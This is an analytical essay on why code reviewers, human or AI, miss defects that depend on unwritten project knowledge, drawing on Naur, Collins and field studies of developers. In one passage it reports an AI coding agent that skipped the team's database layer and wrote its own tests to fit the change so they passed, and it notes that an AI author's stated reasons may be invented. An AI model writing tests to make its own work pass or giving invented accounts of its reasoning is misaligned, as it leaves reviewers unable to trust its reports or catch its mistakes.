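# Unwritten Project Knowledge as a Limit on Code Review

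## What a code reviewer sees and what the change leaves out

In code review, someone other than the author reads a proposed software change before it enters the shared code. In 1976 Michael Fagan, a researcher at IBM, formalized it as a meeting in which a small group went through the code line by line. Those meetings took too long for most teams. Today reviewers usually work alone, when they have time, in a tool that displays the change and collects their comments. They look for bugs, keep the code readable and learn what their colleagues are doing. Some reviewers and many authors are now AI systems.

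One argument about the limits of code review is that a programmer can understand every line of a change and still not know whether it suits the project, because the deciding fact may exist only in a colleague's memory. If that happens often, a reviewer new to the codebase, human or AI, has to guess, and will let through changes that look correct but behave wrongly. How much the reviewer has to guess depends on what they can see.

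### From pull request to merge

In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) had programmers review code with bugs in it. For the experiment, they wrote a small function for an online shop that takes a customer's membership level and returns a discount: nothing at level 1, 10% at levels 2 to 4, and 25% from level 5 up. Suppose a programmer at the shop has rewritten this function and wants the new version in the shared code.

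A developer opens a pull request (PR), a proposal with a title, a description and a diff. The reviewer looks first at the diff, which lists the lines that the change adds and removes. In most projects, a server then runs the automatic tests and posts the result next to the PR. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) represents the PR as a set {C, Δ, M}: the commits C (the saved steps of the author's work), the cumulative diff Δ, and the metadata M, such as title, description and author. The reviewer receives this set together with the existing code and returns comments, some with a suggested fix.

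For *Code Review as Decision-Making*, Gullstrand Heander, Söderberg and Rydenfält (2025) sat beside ten developers at a software company and had them think aloud through 34 real reviews. The reviewers first worked out who wrote the change, which part of the code it affected and what it was for. They then went through the code, judged it and decided what to do next. Reviews took 19 minutes on average and ranged from one minute to 75. In the company's review tool, each reviewer votes between −2 and +2, and a change needs a total of +2 before anyone can merge it into the shared code. Of the 34 reviews, 26 ended in a vote of +1 or +2, often with comments still open, because the reviewers trusted the change's author to deal with them.

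The most obvious gap is the purpose of the change. A diff shows what changed in the code, but the reason appears only if the author writes it in the description or links to an issue, the ticket that holds the original bug report or request. *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description* (Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli, 2026) examined 80,000 PRs from 156 projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, using data from 2019. About 55% stated a purpose and 45% linked an issue. Another count, cited in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), found the link missing in only 34.3% of PRs. The share of PRs that state a purpose may well be lower than 55% in the average project, since Pirouzkhah and colleagues left out projects with few outside contributors because, they argued, core teams rely on shared knowledge and write less detailed descriptions.

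The change also leaves out the code's history, such as whether someone tried the same rewrite two years ago and had to undo it. A diff lists only the lines that changed, so it doesn't show the invoice module that calls the discount function. A reviewer can open those files and search the version history, but has to think of doing so. Gullstrand Heander and her co-authors describe reviewers moving between issue trackers, requirements databases, team chats and test reports to collect what the review tool lacks.

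A change also leaves out what people settled by talking. *Code Review Comprehension* (2025), another study of reviewers at work, reports that reviewers needed less time to build context when they had helped write the issue or had planned the work with the author. In two of the observed reviews, they skipped that step. In *PLOS/Mozilla Scientific Code Review Pilot* (2013), outside programmers read scientists' code without contact with the scientists. All but one remarked that they missed the social context of ordinary review, including an understanding of the goals and priorities behind the code.

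### Two kinds of defect

A *locally visible defect* is one that a competent reader can recognise from the diff alone, without knowing the project. Fregnan and colleagues planted one in code that adds shipping costs by country. The UK branch lacks the "break" statement that should end it, so the program continues into the default branch and charges British customers twice for shipping.

A *context-dependent defect* is one that a reader can recognise only with facts that are not in the diff. Fregnan and colleagues also planted a bug in the discount function. The code grants 10% to levels above 2, so customers at exactly level 2 get no discount. A careful reader can catch the mistake because a comment above the function states the rule. Without that comment, the same bug would be a context-dependent defect, because "above 2" is a sensible place to start a discount and only someone who knows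 the shop's policy could tell that it is wrong.

The policy would then be *implicit context*, meaning a fact that affects whether a change is correct but appears in neither the change nor the documentation. Some implicit context can be inferred from the repository, which holds the project's code and its history. If every other price in the code is in cents, a new one in euros is probably a mistake. Other facts have left no trace, such as a promise made to one customer over the phone. An engineer writing for freeCodeCamp describes a case in between, in which an AI coding agent wrote a change that called the database functions directly and skipped a layer the team always went through. The code worked, and the tests passed because the agent had written new ones to fit it. The engineer says that the information that would have prevented this and similar mistakes did exist, whether in the code,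 in a chat thread or in a senior engineer's head.

In software testing, a *test oracle* is whatever tells a checker what the correct behaviour is, such as a specification, a test or a person who knows. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) explains the term with a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. Given 1900, the function returns "false", but a checker must already know that 1900 was not a leap year to confirm that this is correct. Anyone can look up the leap-year rule, but the oracle for the shop's discount may be someone in the sales department. There may also be more than one such person, and *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) points out that one engineer's oracle may differ from another's.

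### What human reviewers catch

The best-known evidence comes from a study at Microsoft, *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013). To compare what people expect from review with what they get, Bacchelli and Bird watched and interviewed 17 developers from 16 product teams as they reviewed code, sorted 570 review comments by hand, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers.

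Finding defects was the top reason for reviewing among 44% of the programmers and 44% of the managers, but defects made up only 14% of the review comments. Of those 78 comments, 65 concerned logical slips such as a wrong condition in an "if", and six concerned high-level problems. The largest group of comments, 29%, proposed improvements unrelated to correctness: better practices, less dead code, and more readable names.

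Bacchelli and Bird's explanation is that reviewers struggle to understand the change. The second most frequent group of comments was questions and answers about a change's purpose. Understanding the change was also the difficulty that came up most clearly in the interviews, where one senior developer named "understanding the reason of the change" as the hardest part of the job. In the survey, programmers rated finding defects as the goal that requires the most understanding, well above improving the code. In 20% to 40% of cases, reviewers bypassed the tool and talked to the author in person.

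This fits the argument about missing context, but the study alone is not enough to establish it. The link between poor understanding and few defect comments is inferred from interviews and survey answers, since nobody varied how much the reviewers understood and then counted bugs. The sample also included only threads with at least two comments, so it left out any single comment that the author acted on without replying.

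Two years later, three Microsoft engineers argued more bluntly that reviews often fail to find the functional problems that should stop a change. Their evidence, in a two-page talk summary titled *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015), was that only about 15% of review comments point to a possible defect, while at least half concern long-term maintainability. The same inference has since appeared in the textbook chapter *Modern Code Review*, which cites similar percentages as evidence of a "Defect-Finding" fallacy.

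A small share of review comments about defects does not show that reviews find few bugs. Entropic Thoughts' *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs*, a blog post in reply, draws an analogy with lung cancer: only about 15% of smokers get the disease, yet smoking causes more than 80% of the cases. Let d be the number of defects that reviewers comment on (one comment each), c the total number of their comments and m the number of defects they miss. Czerwonka and colleagues report d/c, the share of comments that identify defects. The detection rate, or recall, is d/(d + m), and they give no figure for m. A reviewer who finds all three bugs in a change and adds 17 remarks about naming has a defect share of 15% and a recall of 100%. If the reviewer had missed 27 other bugs in the same change, the share would still be 15%, but the recall would be 10%.

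The blog post's objection holds, but its figure is slightly too high. It estimates that with four comments per review, more than half of all reviews would contain a comment about a defect. Four times 15% does give an average of 0.6 such comments per review, but some reviews will contain more than one. If each comment had an independent 15% chance of being about a defect, the proportion of reviews with at least one would be 1 − 0.85⁴, or about 48%.

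To measure recall, one has to know which bugs are present, and the simplest way is to plant them. Fregnan and colleagues had 106 participants review five files without knowing that two of them contained a planted bug. Of these participants, 52 found the discount bug, 50 found the missing "break", and 30 found neither. File position affected how many caught the discount bug, with 34 of 56 finding it when its file came first and 18 of 50 when it came last.

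Review does find bugs, about half of them in this setting. But Fregnan and colleagues had designed the code to belong to no real project and to need as little prior knowledge as possible, so both bugs were visible in the code itself, and half the reviewers still missed each one. Tiredness and inattention alone can cause many misses. Anyone who blames missing context for a bug that got through has to show that a reviewer with the context would have caught it.

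### The argument in five premises

With these terms the argument can take a stricter form:

1. Whether a change is correct depends on facts about the project, and the diff does not contain all of them.
2. Many of those facts are unwritten.
3. A reviewer who lacks them infers what the author intended from the change itself.
4. If a wrong change agrees with the intent the reviewer has inferred, the reviewer approves it.
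5. AI reviewers are in the same position as a human newcomer, a competent programmer who does not know the codebase.

Premise 1 is close to true by definition, because "correct" means "what the project wants" and code alone does not settle that. How often this matters has to be measured. In *AACR-Bench*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked experienced engineers to mark how much a reviewer must see to make each of 1,505 valid review comments. The changed passage was enough for 754 of them, 518 needed the whole file, and 233 needed the wider repository or the PR's title and description. So about half of the comments depended on something outside the changed passage. The scale has no category for comments that depend on knowledge outside the repository and the PR, such as something said only in a meeting. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) sorts review issues similarly, by whether the evidence lies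 in the changed lines, elsewhere in the same file, or in other files that depend on it.

In its ordinary form, Premise 2 is an empirical claim, and the figures on PR descriptions are initial evidence for it. Its stronger, philosophical form, which goes back to the computer scientist Peter Naur, is that some of what programmers know about their program cannot be fully written down.

Premise 3 is a claim about how people read. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) describes review as reconstructing a colleague's intent and weighing it against the project's context. A newcomer can reconstruct the intent but knows little of the context to weigh it against. Asking whoever wrote the change would help, but the paper notes that this doesn't work when the writer is a language model, because its account of its reasons may be invented.

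Premise 4 is partly a matter of logic, since a reviewer who takes the standard from the change itself will find that the change meets it. Whether reviewers stop there is an empirical question, because they can also ask for an explanation. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* lists both reactions to an unexplained PR: some reviewers send a string of questions, and others write "LGTM" ("looks good to me") and move on. The argument holds only if the second reaction is common.

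Premise 5 is also empirical, and it is the premise most likely to change as the tools improve. An AI reviewer can often read more than the diff. *DeputyDev* (2025) describes one that receives the title, the description, the diff, the related ticket, the team's page about the planned approach and relevant pieces of existing code. The paper calls this context self-sufficient, but that is true only if somebody wrote the deciding fact in one of those places. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) found that automated tools rarely raise points about design, maintainability or documentation, which often depend on knowledge of the particular repository. In its example, a human reviewer asked for a different way of checking a setting, to match the existing code. A tool could have found that convention by searching, so the example shows a failure to use available information. It doesn't show how a tool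 would handle facts that are in no file.

Benchmarks are poorly suited to settling this. Pereira and colleagues, for instance, used a language model to discard every bug it classified as impossible to infer from the code, and the best agents they tested still caught only about a third of the rest. Unwritten knowledge doesn't explain those misses, and the filter removed the bugs that would test premise 5.

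## Why project knowledge stays unwritten

The facts in premise 2 may be unwritten because nobody can put them into words, or because nobody has. A reviewer who lacks the knowledge is equally stuck in both cases, but the remedies differ. Solo Dev Musings' *Naur's Actual Argument* points out that more effort would make up for a shortage of time, but no amount of effort helps if words cannot express the knowledge.

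### Naur's theory of the program

The best-known case for the "cannot" reading is Peter Naur's essay *Programming as Theory Building* (1985). Naur argued that programmers mainly produce their own understanding of how a program deals with some part of the world, and that the code and documents are secondary. He called this understanding a *theory* in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense, in which people have a theory of an activity if they can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

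Ryle's book *The Concept of Mind* (1949) also argued against reducing such abilities to rules. People can follow a rule well or badly. If following it well meant obeying further rules, those would need rules of their own, and so on without end. At some point a person must simply be able to do the thing. The physical chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the term *tacit knowledge* for what people know and use without having put it into words. Riding a bicycle is the stock example, since few riders can explain how they do it.

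According to Naur, a programmer who has the theory of a program can do three things that go beyond its documentation: explain how the program relates to the world, justify why each part is the way it is, and modify it sensibly when the world changes. At the online shop with the membership discounts, such a programmer could explain which customers the levels stand for and justify the jump to 25% at level 5. If the sales department then asked for a discount for members who renew early, the programmer could tell whether that is a new membership level or something closer to a coupon, and therefore where its code belongs.

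The ability to modify a program matters most for code review. Naur observed that programmers can usually make a given change in many ways that all produce correct behavior. Some fit the theory, and others are patches unrelated to the rest of the design. He thought that only someone with the theory can tell them apart. The AI-written change that skipped a team's usual database layer and still passed its tests is a recent example of such a patch.

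Naur concluded that because the theory cannot be expressed, newcomers have to acquire it by working closely with people who already have it, much as music students learn to play. He considered a program "dead" once the last team with the theory breaks up, even if the program still runs and produces useful results. He held that reviving it from the documentation alone is "strictly impossible", and that a new team should usually discard the code and solve the problem afresh.

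### What his two cases show

Naur supported this with two cases that he had experienced himself or heard about from people who had. In one, group A had written a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger programming language and a different computer. B had the annotated code, extensive written design discussion and A's personal advice. Even so, several of B's major proposals made no use of facilities the compiler already had and relied on patches that would have ruined its structure. A's members spotted this instantly and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over B's compiler without A's help. About ten years on, a member of A learned that the original structure was still visible, but that many different additions had made it ineffective.

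A was in effect reviewing the work of capable newcomers, and the case is good evidence that such a reviewer can see things the newcomers miss. It is weaker evidence that A's knowledge could not be written down, because A had written down much of it, including a long discussion of the facilities B neglected. According to *Holding A Theory*, B lacked a sense of which parts of the documentation were significant for its own needs. A could hardly have supplied this beforehand without knowing what B would want to add. But once B made a concrete proposal, A seems to have had no trouble saying what was wrong with it.

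The other case is a system for monitoring industrial production, with about 200,000 lines of code in each installation. The producer's fault-finders had worked on it full time for years, starting when it was still being designed. They relied almost entirely on their own knowledge and the annotated code, and could not think of any other documentation that would help. The programmers who ran individual installations had documentation and full guidance from the producer, yet regularly had problems, usually because they had misunderstood the documentation. The fault-finders could easily clear these problems up.

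If the fault-finders could easily clear up the difficulties, they must have been able to put at least that much of their knowledge into words, and somebody could have written it down afterwards. Their failure to imagine useful documentation proves little, because they needed it least. The case also compares programmers who had years of full-time experience with programmers who didn't, so it shows that experience helps. To show that writing could not have helped as much, Naur would have needed a third group with better documents.

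Naur's general argument is stronger than his cases. To modify a program well, a programmer has to recognise that a new demand resembles something the program already does. Naur claimed that criteria can't capture such resemblances, just as they can't capture what makes two faces, tunes or wines alike. He compared this to Newton's mechanics, where a person must know that force equals mass times acceleration and also see that a pendulum and a planet are both cases of it. If he is right, nobody can write a rule book that prepares a newcomer for every future change.

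People can still write a lot down. Documents can hold worked examples or the answer to a single question, and Naur himself says that someone with the theory can present parts of it "in response to questions or demands". So even on his view, a programmer can often put a particular piece into words when somebody asks. But the programmer cannot write out in advance everything that anyone might need.

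This difference matters for code review because a review concerns one change at a time. A reviewer can find out in one line whether level 2 customers get a discount, if the reviewer thinks to ask and the person who knows is still around. Naur's argument is stronger when the reviewer must judge whether a change fits the design, which depends on the resemblances Naur had in mind.

Some programmers reject the view that project knowledge cannot be written down. Sweigart (2025), in *Summary of "Programming as Theory Building"*, thinks that good documentation could prepare a new programmer without any mentoring, and that it usually falls short because organisations want to ship the software as soon as it works. He also thinks that a patient reader can come to understand a program from its source code, though inefficiently. His evidence is his own experience, so it is no stronger than Naur's.

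### Knowledge that is tacit "for no deep reason"

The sociologist Harry Collins has spent decades studying how scientists learn techniques from one another. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) defines tacit knowledge as what scientists can pass on through personal contact but which "cannot be, or has not been" set out in words, diagrams or formulae. The definition covers both knowledge that cannot be set out and knowledge that nobody has set out yet, and the paper's case shows how extensive the second kind can be.

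The quality factor, or Q, of a crystal indicates how slowly its vibrations die away. For about 20 years, a Moscow group reported values for sapphire of up to 4 × 10⁸, while laboratories elsewhere never got above about 5 × 10⁷. In the summer of 1999, after a Moscow physicist spent a second week in their laboratory, a Glasgow group measured more than 10⁸. They had learned from watching him to hang the crystal on a very short thread, to spend half as long pumping out the air before trial runs, and to keep varying the set-up for days before believing a low reading.

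All of that would fit in a paragraph. One published diagram showed the short thread, but readers could easily take it for a schematic drawing. Similarly, group B could read about the compiler's facilities without seeing their use. Collins attributes such gaps partly to *mismatched salience*, in which the expert doesn't realise what the other person needs to hear and the other person doesn't know what to ask. He also describes *unrecognised knowledge*, where experts do something in a certain way without noticing that it matters. Apprentices can copy the habit without either side noticing.

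Collins later sorted tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds, which he describes in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviews of his book on the subject. Somatic knowledge is what the body can do, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective knowledge comes from belonging to a society, and Collins does not foresee anyone spelling it out. His example is a master baker's judgement of how much a loaf may vary and still be acceptable. Relational knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason": somebody is keeping it secret or hasn't thought to mention it.

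People who lack a piece of knowledge can't tell which of these kinds it is, because in each case they have to get it from someone who has it. Collins thinks this is probably why nobody had separated the three before. It would also explain why programmers so often confuse knowledge that cannot be written down with knowledge that simply was not. When only one colleague can answer a question, the knowledge seems inseparable from that person, even if it would fit in a comment above the function.

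Under this classification, the shop's discount policy and a promise made to a customer over the phone are both relational. Somatic knowledge hardly matters for reading code. Collective knowledge does matter, for instance when a maintainer (an experienced programmer who decides what enters the shared code) judges how rough a quick fix may be just before a release. A team can write guidelines, but someone still has to decide when a fix is too rough. The "cannot" reading is most plausible for judgements like this one, but the usual examples for the review argument are mostly facts that nobody wrote down.

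### How often the reason for code is missing

Field studies of programmers can show how much knowledge is unwritten, though not whether anyone could have written it. In *Maintaining Mental Models*, LaToza, Venolia and DeLine (2006) surveyed developers at Microsoft, interviewed eleven, and then ran a second survey to test what they had heard. In the first survey, 104 developers rated 19 possible problems. The problem most often rated serious, by 66%, was understanding the rationale behind a piece of code. On more specific questions, 82% agreed that it takes a lot of effort to find out why code is implemented the way it is, and 73% said the same about finding out whether it was meant as a temporary workaround. Understanding other people's code was a serious problem for 56%, compared with 17% for code they had written themselves a while ago.

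The developers looked for answers in the code first. If that failed, they usually skipped the specifications and design documents and asked a colleague in person. One interviewee traced an error into code he didn't own, so he asked a second developer about the reasons behind it and made a change that didn't work. He went back and learned that the problem involved code a third developer was working on, who was at lunch, so the work stopped until he returned.

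Surveys record what people remember and think, whereas Ko, DeLine and Venolia (2007) observed developers at work for *Information Needs in Collocated Software Development Teams*. They sat with 17 developers at the same company for about 90 minutes each and noted what information each developer looked for, which sources they used and whether they found it. *The Next IDE* (Venolia, 2010), a set of slides, reproduces the results. Developers searched 18 times for why code was implemented in a particular way. They found an answer five times, put off seven searches and gave up on one, and five searches were still open when the observation ended. Counting those put off or given up as unsuccessful, 44% of these searches failed, compared with 15% of the searches for what the program was supposed to do.

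Colleagues were the most common source of information, used in 83 of 302 lookups, or 27%. Those lookups covered every type of question, including what coworkers were busy with, not just the reasons for code. Developers seem to have depended on colleagues more for design questions. Ko and colleagues write that in most cases the knowledge existed only in coworkers' minds, and 15 of the 17 developers postponed decisions because they lacked it. One of them described long design meetings that ended in agreement, and added that "what never gets written in the spec is why we decided on that".

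LaToza and Myers (2010), in *Hard-to-Answer Questions about Code*, asked 179 Microsoft developers which hard questions about code they had recently had. The developers reported 371 questions. Rationale was the largest of the 21 categories, with 42 questions, but these made up only 11% of the total. Fourteen were about why something was done this way, 15 about why it wasn't done another way, and nine about whether the code was intentional, accidental or a hack. LaToza and Myers warn that such counts reflect what people remember and find difficult, which may differ from how often a question comes up.

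All of this evidence comes from one company between 2006 and 2010. Most of the developers LaToza and colleagues surveyed were in teams of two to four people, almost always working in the same place. Asking a teammate was easy, so people had less reason to write things down. In an open-source project whose contributors live on different continents, more of the discussion has to happen in writing, and the share of reasons that exist only in someone's head could well be smaller.

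### Who pays for writing it down

LaToza and colleagues were struck that developers who finally got an answer almost never recorded it, so the next person had to repeat the search. Interviewees explained that adding a comment meant changing a file and submitting the change, with possible reviews, test runs and conflicts with other people's edits. Some felt that they didn't know the code well enough to put a permanent explanation in it, or feared that colleagues would treat them as the expert from then on.

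According to Venolia's slides, recording a decision is worthwhile if it takes less effort than the searches it will save. Suppose that a note takes ten minutes to write and later saves three colleagues 20 minutes each. The team gains 50 minutes overall, but the author loses ten, perhaps to help people they have never met. The author also benefits if colleagues interrupt them less often, and 62% of the developers in the first survey called frequent task switching at the request of teammates or managers a serious problem. But that benefit is uncertain and comes later, while the author has to spend the ten minutes now.

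Even a selfless author has to guess which facts someone will need. If only one note in ten reaches its three readers, the expected saving is six minutes per note, and writing them all takes the team more time than it saves. Ko and colleagues therefore suggest that recording design knowledge on demand may work better than recording everything. This helps with questions people know to ask, so it does less for a reviewer who doesn't know there is anything to ask about.

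The expert is also a poor judge of what needs writing down, for the reasons Collins gives. Someone who has worked on the shop for years may never think to mention that level 2 gets a discount, because everybody they talk to knows it. Newcomers notice such gaps more easily, but they have the least time to spare and the least confidence that their explanation is right.

Documents also go out of date. A reader who suspects this has to check the document against the code, which takes away much of the effort the document was meant to save and much of the reason to write another. Developers interviewed by LaToza and colleagues said that people write design documents to organise their thinking and get a design approved, but seldom read them later and almost never update them. In the second survey, however, respondents said that their teams kept 51% of such documents up to date. LaToza and colleagues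 could not reconcile the two results, but under either one a reader could not rely on a document being current.

Code review itself could be a remedy, because authors have to give their reasons during it. *Can Peer Code Reviews be Exploited for Later Information Needs?* (Sutherland and Venolia, 2009) found that participants in reviews at Microsoft stated the rationale for a design explicitly, but that the tools and practices of the time did little to preserve it or help anyone find it again.

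### What the code and its history preserve

*Decomposing the Rationale of Code Commits* (Al Safwan and Servant, 2019) reports more encouraging results from interviews with 20 developers and a survey of another 24 about the reasons behind individual commits. Seventy per cent said they recorded the rationale often or almost always, and only 11% said they rarely or almost never found it when they looked. The participants reported their own habits, and many were recruited through personal contacts and university mailing lists, so the figures may be too favourable. They are still evidence against the claim that the reasons for code generally go unwritten.

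Breaking "the reason" for a change into its components resolves part of the conflict with the Microsoft studies. The participants distinguished 15 components, including the goal of the change, the constraints on it and the alternatives that the author considered. Developers could often find the goal, but they seldom recorded the alternatives, why they had chosen one of them, the constraints, or how finished the code was. In an example from the paper, a programmer sorts a product list with a method called heap sort because the software must run on devices with little memory. The description "sort products by price" gives the goal but not the memory constraint. A later programmer who reads only that might switch to a faster method that needs more memory, and a reviewer with the same description would have no reason to object.

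*Holding A Theory* makes a more general objection to Naur. It argues that a theory is spread over people, organisations, source files, documents and running systems, not just programmers' heads, and that the code passes on part of it. Names and structure show a reader how the original programmers divided up the problem. If a compiler offers simple ways to add features, the essay argues, its programmers ought to be able to document those ways, or build examples of them into the code, so that a newcomer finds them. The essay adds that language models are good at following such traces, although it denies that they have the theory.

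This seems right as far as it goes, and Naur's own compiler supports it, since the original structure was still visible after ten years of bad additions. But the person who reported this belonged to group A and knew what to look for. To someone else, a deliberate decision and an accident can look the same in the code, which is why Microsoft's developers were asking whether a piece of code was intentional or a hack. Anyone can read the memory-saving sort, but they can't tell from the code whether the programmer chose it for the small devices or just happened to know it best.

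## How a reviewer without the context guesses, and how a wrong change is approved

When the code doesn't answer a question, as with the memory-saving sort, programmers usually assume the most likely explanation and read on, and they are often right. Reviewers do the same with a proposed change, but they then judge the code by their guess about its purpose.

### A filter that stops the refunds

Suppose the online shop has a function called `open_orders`. The shop treats an order as open until it has delivered the goods or refunded the customer, so the function also returns cancelled orders that still await a refund. Every night a refund job gets the list from this function and refunds the cancelled orders. Nobody has written down that the job depends on the list including cancelled orders.

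The warehouse uses the same function for its packing list, and the staff complain that cancelled orders keep appearing there. A developer who has never heard of the refund job opens a PR titled "Exclude cancelled orders". The description explains the problem with the packing list, and the diff replaces one line:

```
  def open_orders(orders):
-     return [o for o in orders if not o.closed]
+     return [o for o in orders if not o.closed and not o.cancelled]
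```

The developer adds a test that creates an ordinary order and a cancelled one and checks that the function returns only the ordinary one. All the tests pass, including those for the refund job, which use a fixed list of orders and never call `open_orders`. If the reviewer approves the change, the refund job will find no cancelled orders that night and finish without an error. Refunds will stop, and the shop may not notice until customers complain.

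A reviewer who doesn't know about the refund job sees nothing wrong. The PR has a clear purpose and a sensible reason, the code matches the title, and there is a passing test. Even the function's name fits the change, because in ordinary English a cancelled order isn't open.

### From the title to an expectation

*Code Review Comprehension* gives the most detailed account of what reviewers do at this point. Its researchers watched ten experienced reviewers work through 25 changes from their own queues. In 23 of these reviews, the reviewer began by gathering context. The most common source was the title and description, used in 21 reviews, compared with 11 for the issue tracker and ten for the PR discussion.

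From this material the reviewers worked out what problem the author was trying to solve, and often what the solution would look like. One reviewer read a title about a counter for "lazy loads" (fetching data only when a program needs it) and correctly guessed that the author would count the loads per request and log the total. The researchers distinguish this *expected* solution from the *ideal* one, the best version the reviewer can imagine. Reviewers did not always insist on the ideal, and one decided to approve a change because it was "pretty much what I expected to see".

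Gullstrand Heander and colleagues compare reviewing to the psychologist Gary Klein's account of how fire commanders make decisions. According to Klein, experienced commanders recognise a situation as typical, so they know what to expect and what usually works without listing and weighing options. They look for more information only if something doesn't fit. One reviewer in the study started with the repository and the author's name, because these were enough to infer what the colleague was working on. Another saw that the author had been in charge of a test framework for years and concluded there would be no need to nag about tests.

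A newcomer who reviews the `open_orders` change would go through the same steps:

1. The title and description tell the newcomer that cancelled orders clutter the packing list.
2. The newcomer infers that the author wants the function to leave them out.
3. This is a familiar kind of task, so the newcomer expects an extra condition in the filter and a test for it.
4. The diff contains both.
5. Nothing is out of place, so the newcomer has no reason to look further and approves.

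The small size of the change makes this more likely. In the 25 observed reviews, reviewers approved four of the seven single-file changes outright and one of the 18 changes that touched several files. One participant said that little can go wrong in a single line of code, and that automated tools would have caught most of it anyway. Another relied on the automatic tests for very big PRs, taking a pass as a sign that existing behaviour was unaffected. Relying on the tests would have misled both of them about `open_orders`.

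However, these reviewers were not careless. They asked for changes or left comments in 20 of the 25 reviews, and small changes probably do contain fewer mistakes. The researchers recruited people with long experience or a reputation as great reviewers, so the study can't show how newcomers behave. Participants could often base their expectations on something other than the PR, such as a solution they had already agreed on with the author or their knowledge of the system. A newcomer has only general programming experience and what the author wrote.

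### What the comparison can test

Let W be what the project wants, A what the author set out to do, and C what the code does. The change is correct if C matches W. An honest author can misunderstand what the project wants, so that A differs from W, or make a slip in the code, so that C differs from A. A programmer who knows that level 2 customers get a discount but types "above 2" has made a slip. In the `open_orders` change, the code did what the author intended, but the author had misunderstood what the project wanted.

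A reviewer who doesn't know W has to estimate A from the title and description and compare C with that estimate. A careful enough comparison can expose every slip, but it can't expose a wrong intention, because both sides of it come from the author. Since the reviewer is using the author's test oracle, a change can pass the review by being consistent even if it is incorrect.

The title, the code and the test amount to one piece of evidence, because the same person wrote all three on the basis of the same belief. They would agree just as well if that belief were false, so their agreement is good evidence that the author carried out the plan but almost no evidence that the plan was right. The function's name is more independent, since somebody else probably chose it years ago. But the name may be what misled the author, and it will mislead the reviewer in the same way.

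It is still worth checking whether the description matches the code, since one developer interviewed for a study of reviewers' questions had seen descriptions that had nothing in common with the code. The check becomes weaker when the author explains less, and Pirouzkhah and colleagues cite a count in which 34% of PRs had no description. With only the code to go on, a reviewer might see a filter, conclude that the author wanted a filter, and approve it, a test that almost any working code would pass. A fuller description of the `open_orders` change would not have told a newcomer about the refunds, but it might have included a sentence such as "nothing else needs the cancelled orders", which a colleague who knew better could have contradicted.

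The PR for `open_orders` contains no warning sign, so even an unbiased newcomer who read the same material would approve it. *Confirmation bias*, the tendency to seek and favour information that fits what one already believes, therefore isn't needed to explain the approval. *Towards debiasing code review support* (Jetzen, Devroey and colleagues, 2024) treats it as one of the biases that harm code review and presents prototype tools to counter it. Such tools could help a reviewer who overlooks a warning sign.

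Reviewers may also be harder to mislead than the talk of bias suggests. *Primers or Reminders?* (Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli, 2020) reports an experiment in which 85 developers reviewed code with planted bugs. Some of them saw a comment from an earlier reviewer pointing out one bug. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, the comment did not make them less likely to find bugs of other kinds, although a separate psychological test showed that about 70% of the participants were prone to being swayed by whatever comes to mind most easily. When the comment concerned a type of bug that reviewers normally ignore, it helped them find another of that type. The experiment varied a comment rather than the title or description, so it leaves open whether a misleading title would do more harm.

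### Plausible guesses in a well-documented program

Letovsky and Soloway (1986), in *Delocalized Plans and Program Comprehension*, give older evidence that competent programmers guess wrongly when the reason for a line of code lies elsewhere in the program. They videotaped six professional programmers, four experts with 3 to 20 years of experience and two juniors, adding a feature to a program of about 300 lines that managed a small personnel database. The feature was to let users restore a record they had deleted earlier in the same session. The programmers had to think aloud, and they were given an overview of the program, a description of each routine and its variables, a chart of which routines called which, and a sample session. Some remarked that this was better documentation than usual. Three of the six finished within 90 minutes.

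The trouble came from what Letovsky and Soloway call *delocalized plans*, in which the lines that together achieve one purpose are scattered across the program. A reader who looks at one of those lines may not see what it is for.

One such line was in the routine that deleted records. It added 1 to a variable called NCHNGE, which, according to the documentation, contained the number of changes made to the database during the session. A programmer using this routine as a template for the new one, which restored records, asked, "Is restoring a record a change? I guess so." He copied the line unchanged. But the program used the count only to decide, at the end of the session, whether to save the database. Restoring a record undoes a deletion, so his routine should have subtracted 1. In his version, deleting a record and then restoring it leaves the counter at 2 instead of 0, so the program saves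 an unchanged database.

The deletion routine also set a variable called IREC to 0. The documentation described IREC as the position of the current record, or 0 if there was none. One of the more experienced programmers immediately explained that the record was gone, so its position should be 0. His explanation was plausible but wrong, because the line was there to switch off a shortcut for users who worked on the same record twice in a row. Because he didn't know this, his version searched the whole database unnecessarily whenever a user restored a record straight after deleting it. Another programmer was very confused by the line, traced the variable through the program and found out what it did. Two of the six read past the line without visible reaction.

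The confused programmer therefore reached the right answer, while the one with a ready explanation did not. Experience may have made the false explanation easier to find, though that can't be established from a single pair of programmers.

Letovsky and Soloway trace the mistake about NCHNGE to documentation that gave the variable's *role* (what it contains) but not its *goal* (why the program keeps it). A comment on `open_orders` could also omit the goal. "Returns all orders that are not closed" is accurate, but a reader wouldn't learn from it that the refund job depends on the cancelled ones.

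They also suggest that programmers are most likely to believe something they haven't checked when checking seems to take a lot of effort, the assumption is very plausible, and the matter seems unimportant. The new filter for `open_orders` is very plausible and looks like tidying up. How much effort it takes to check depends on where the missing fact is.

The study is limited as evidence about code review because it had only six participants, and they were writing code rather than approving someone else's. Their mistakes wasted computing time but did not produce wrong results. But every fact they missed was in the 300-line program in front of them, and most reviewers work with far larger programs.

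### Where the missing fact lies

In the easiest version of the `open_orders` example, the refund job is in the same repository, so a search for the function's name finds the packing list, the tests and the refund job. The reviewer still has to think to search, open the right file and notice that the job picks out cancelled orders, but this might take five minutes. In this version, the fact is written in the code, where anyone can read it. If the refund job's tests had called the real function instead of using a fixed list, they would have failed before the review began.

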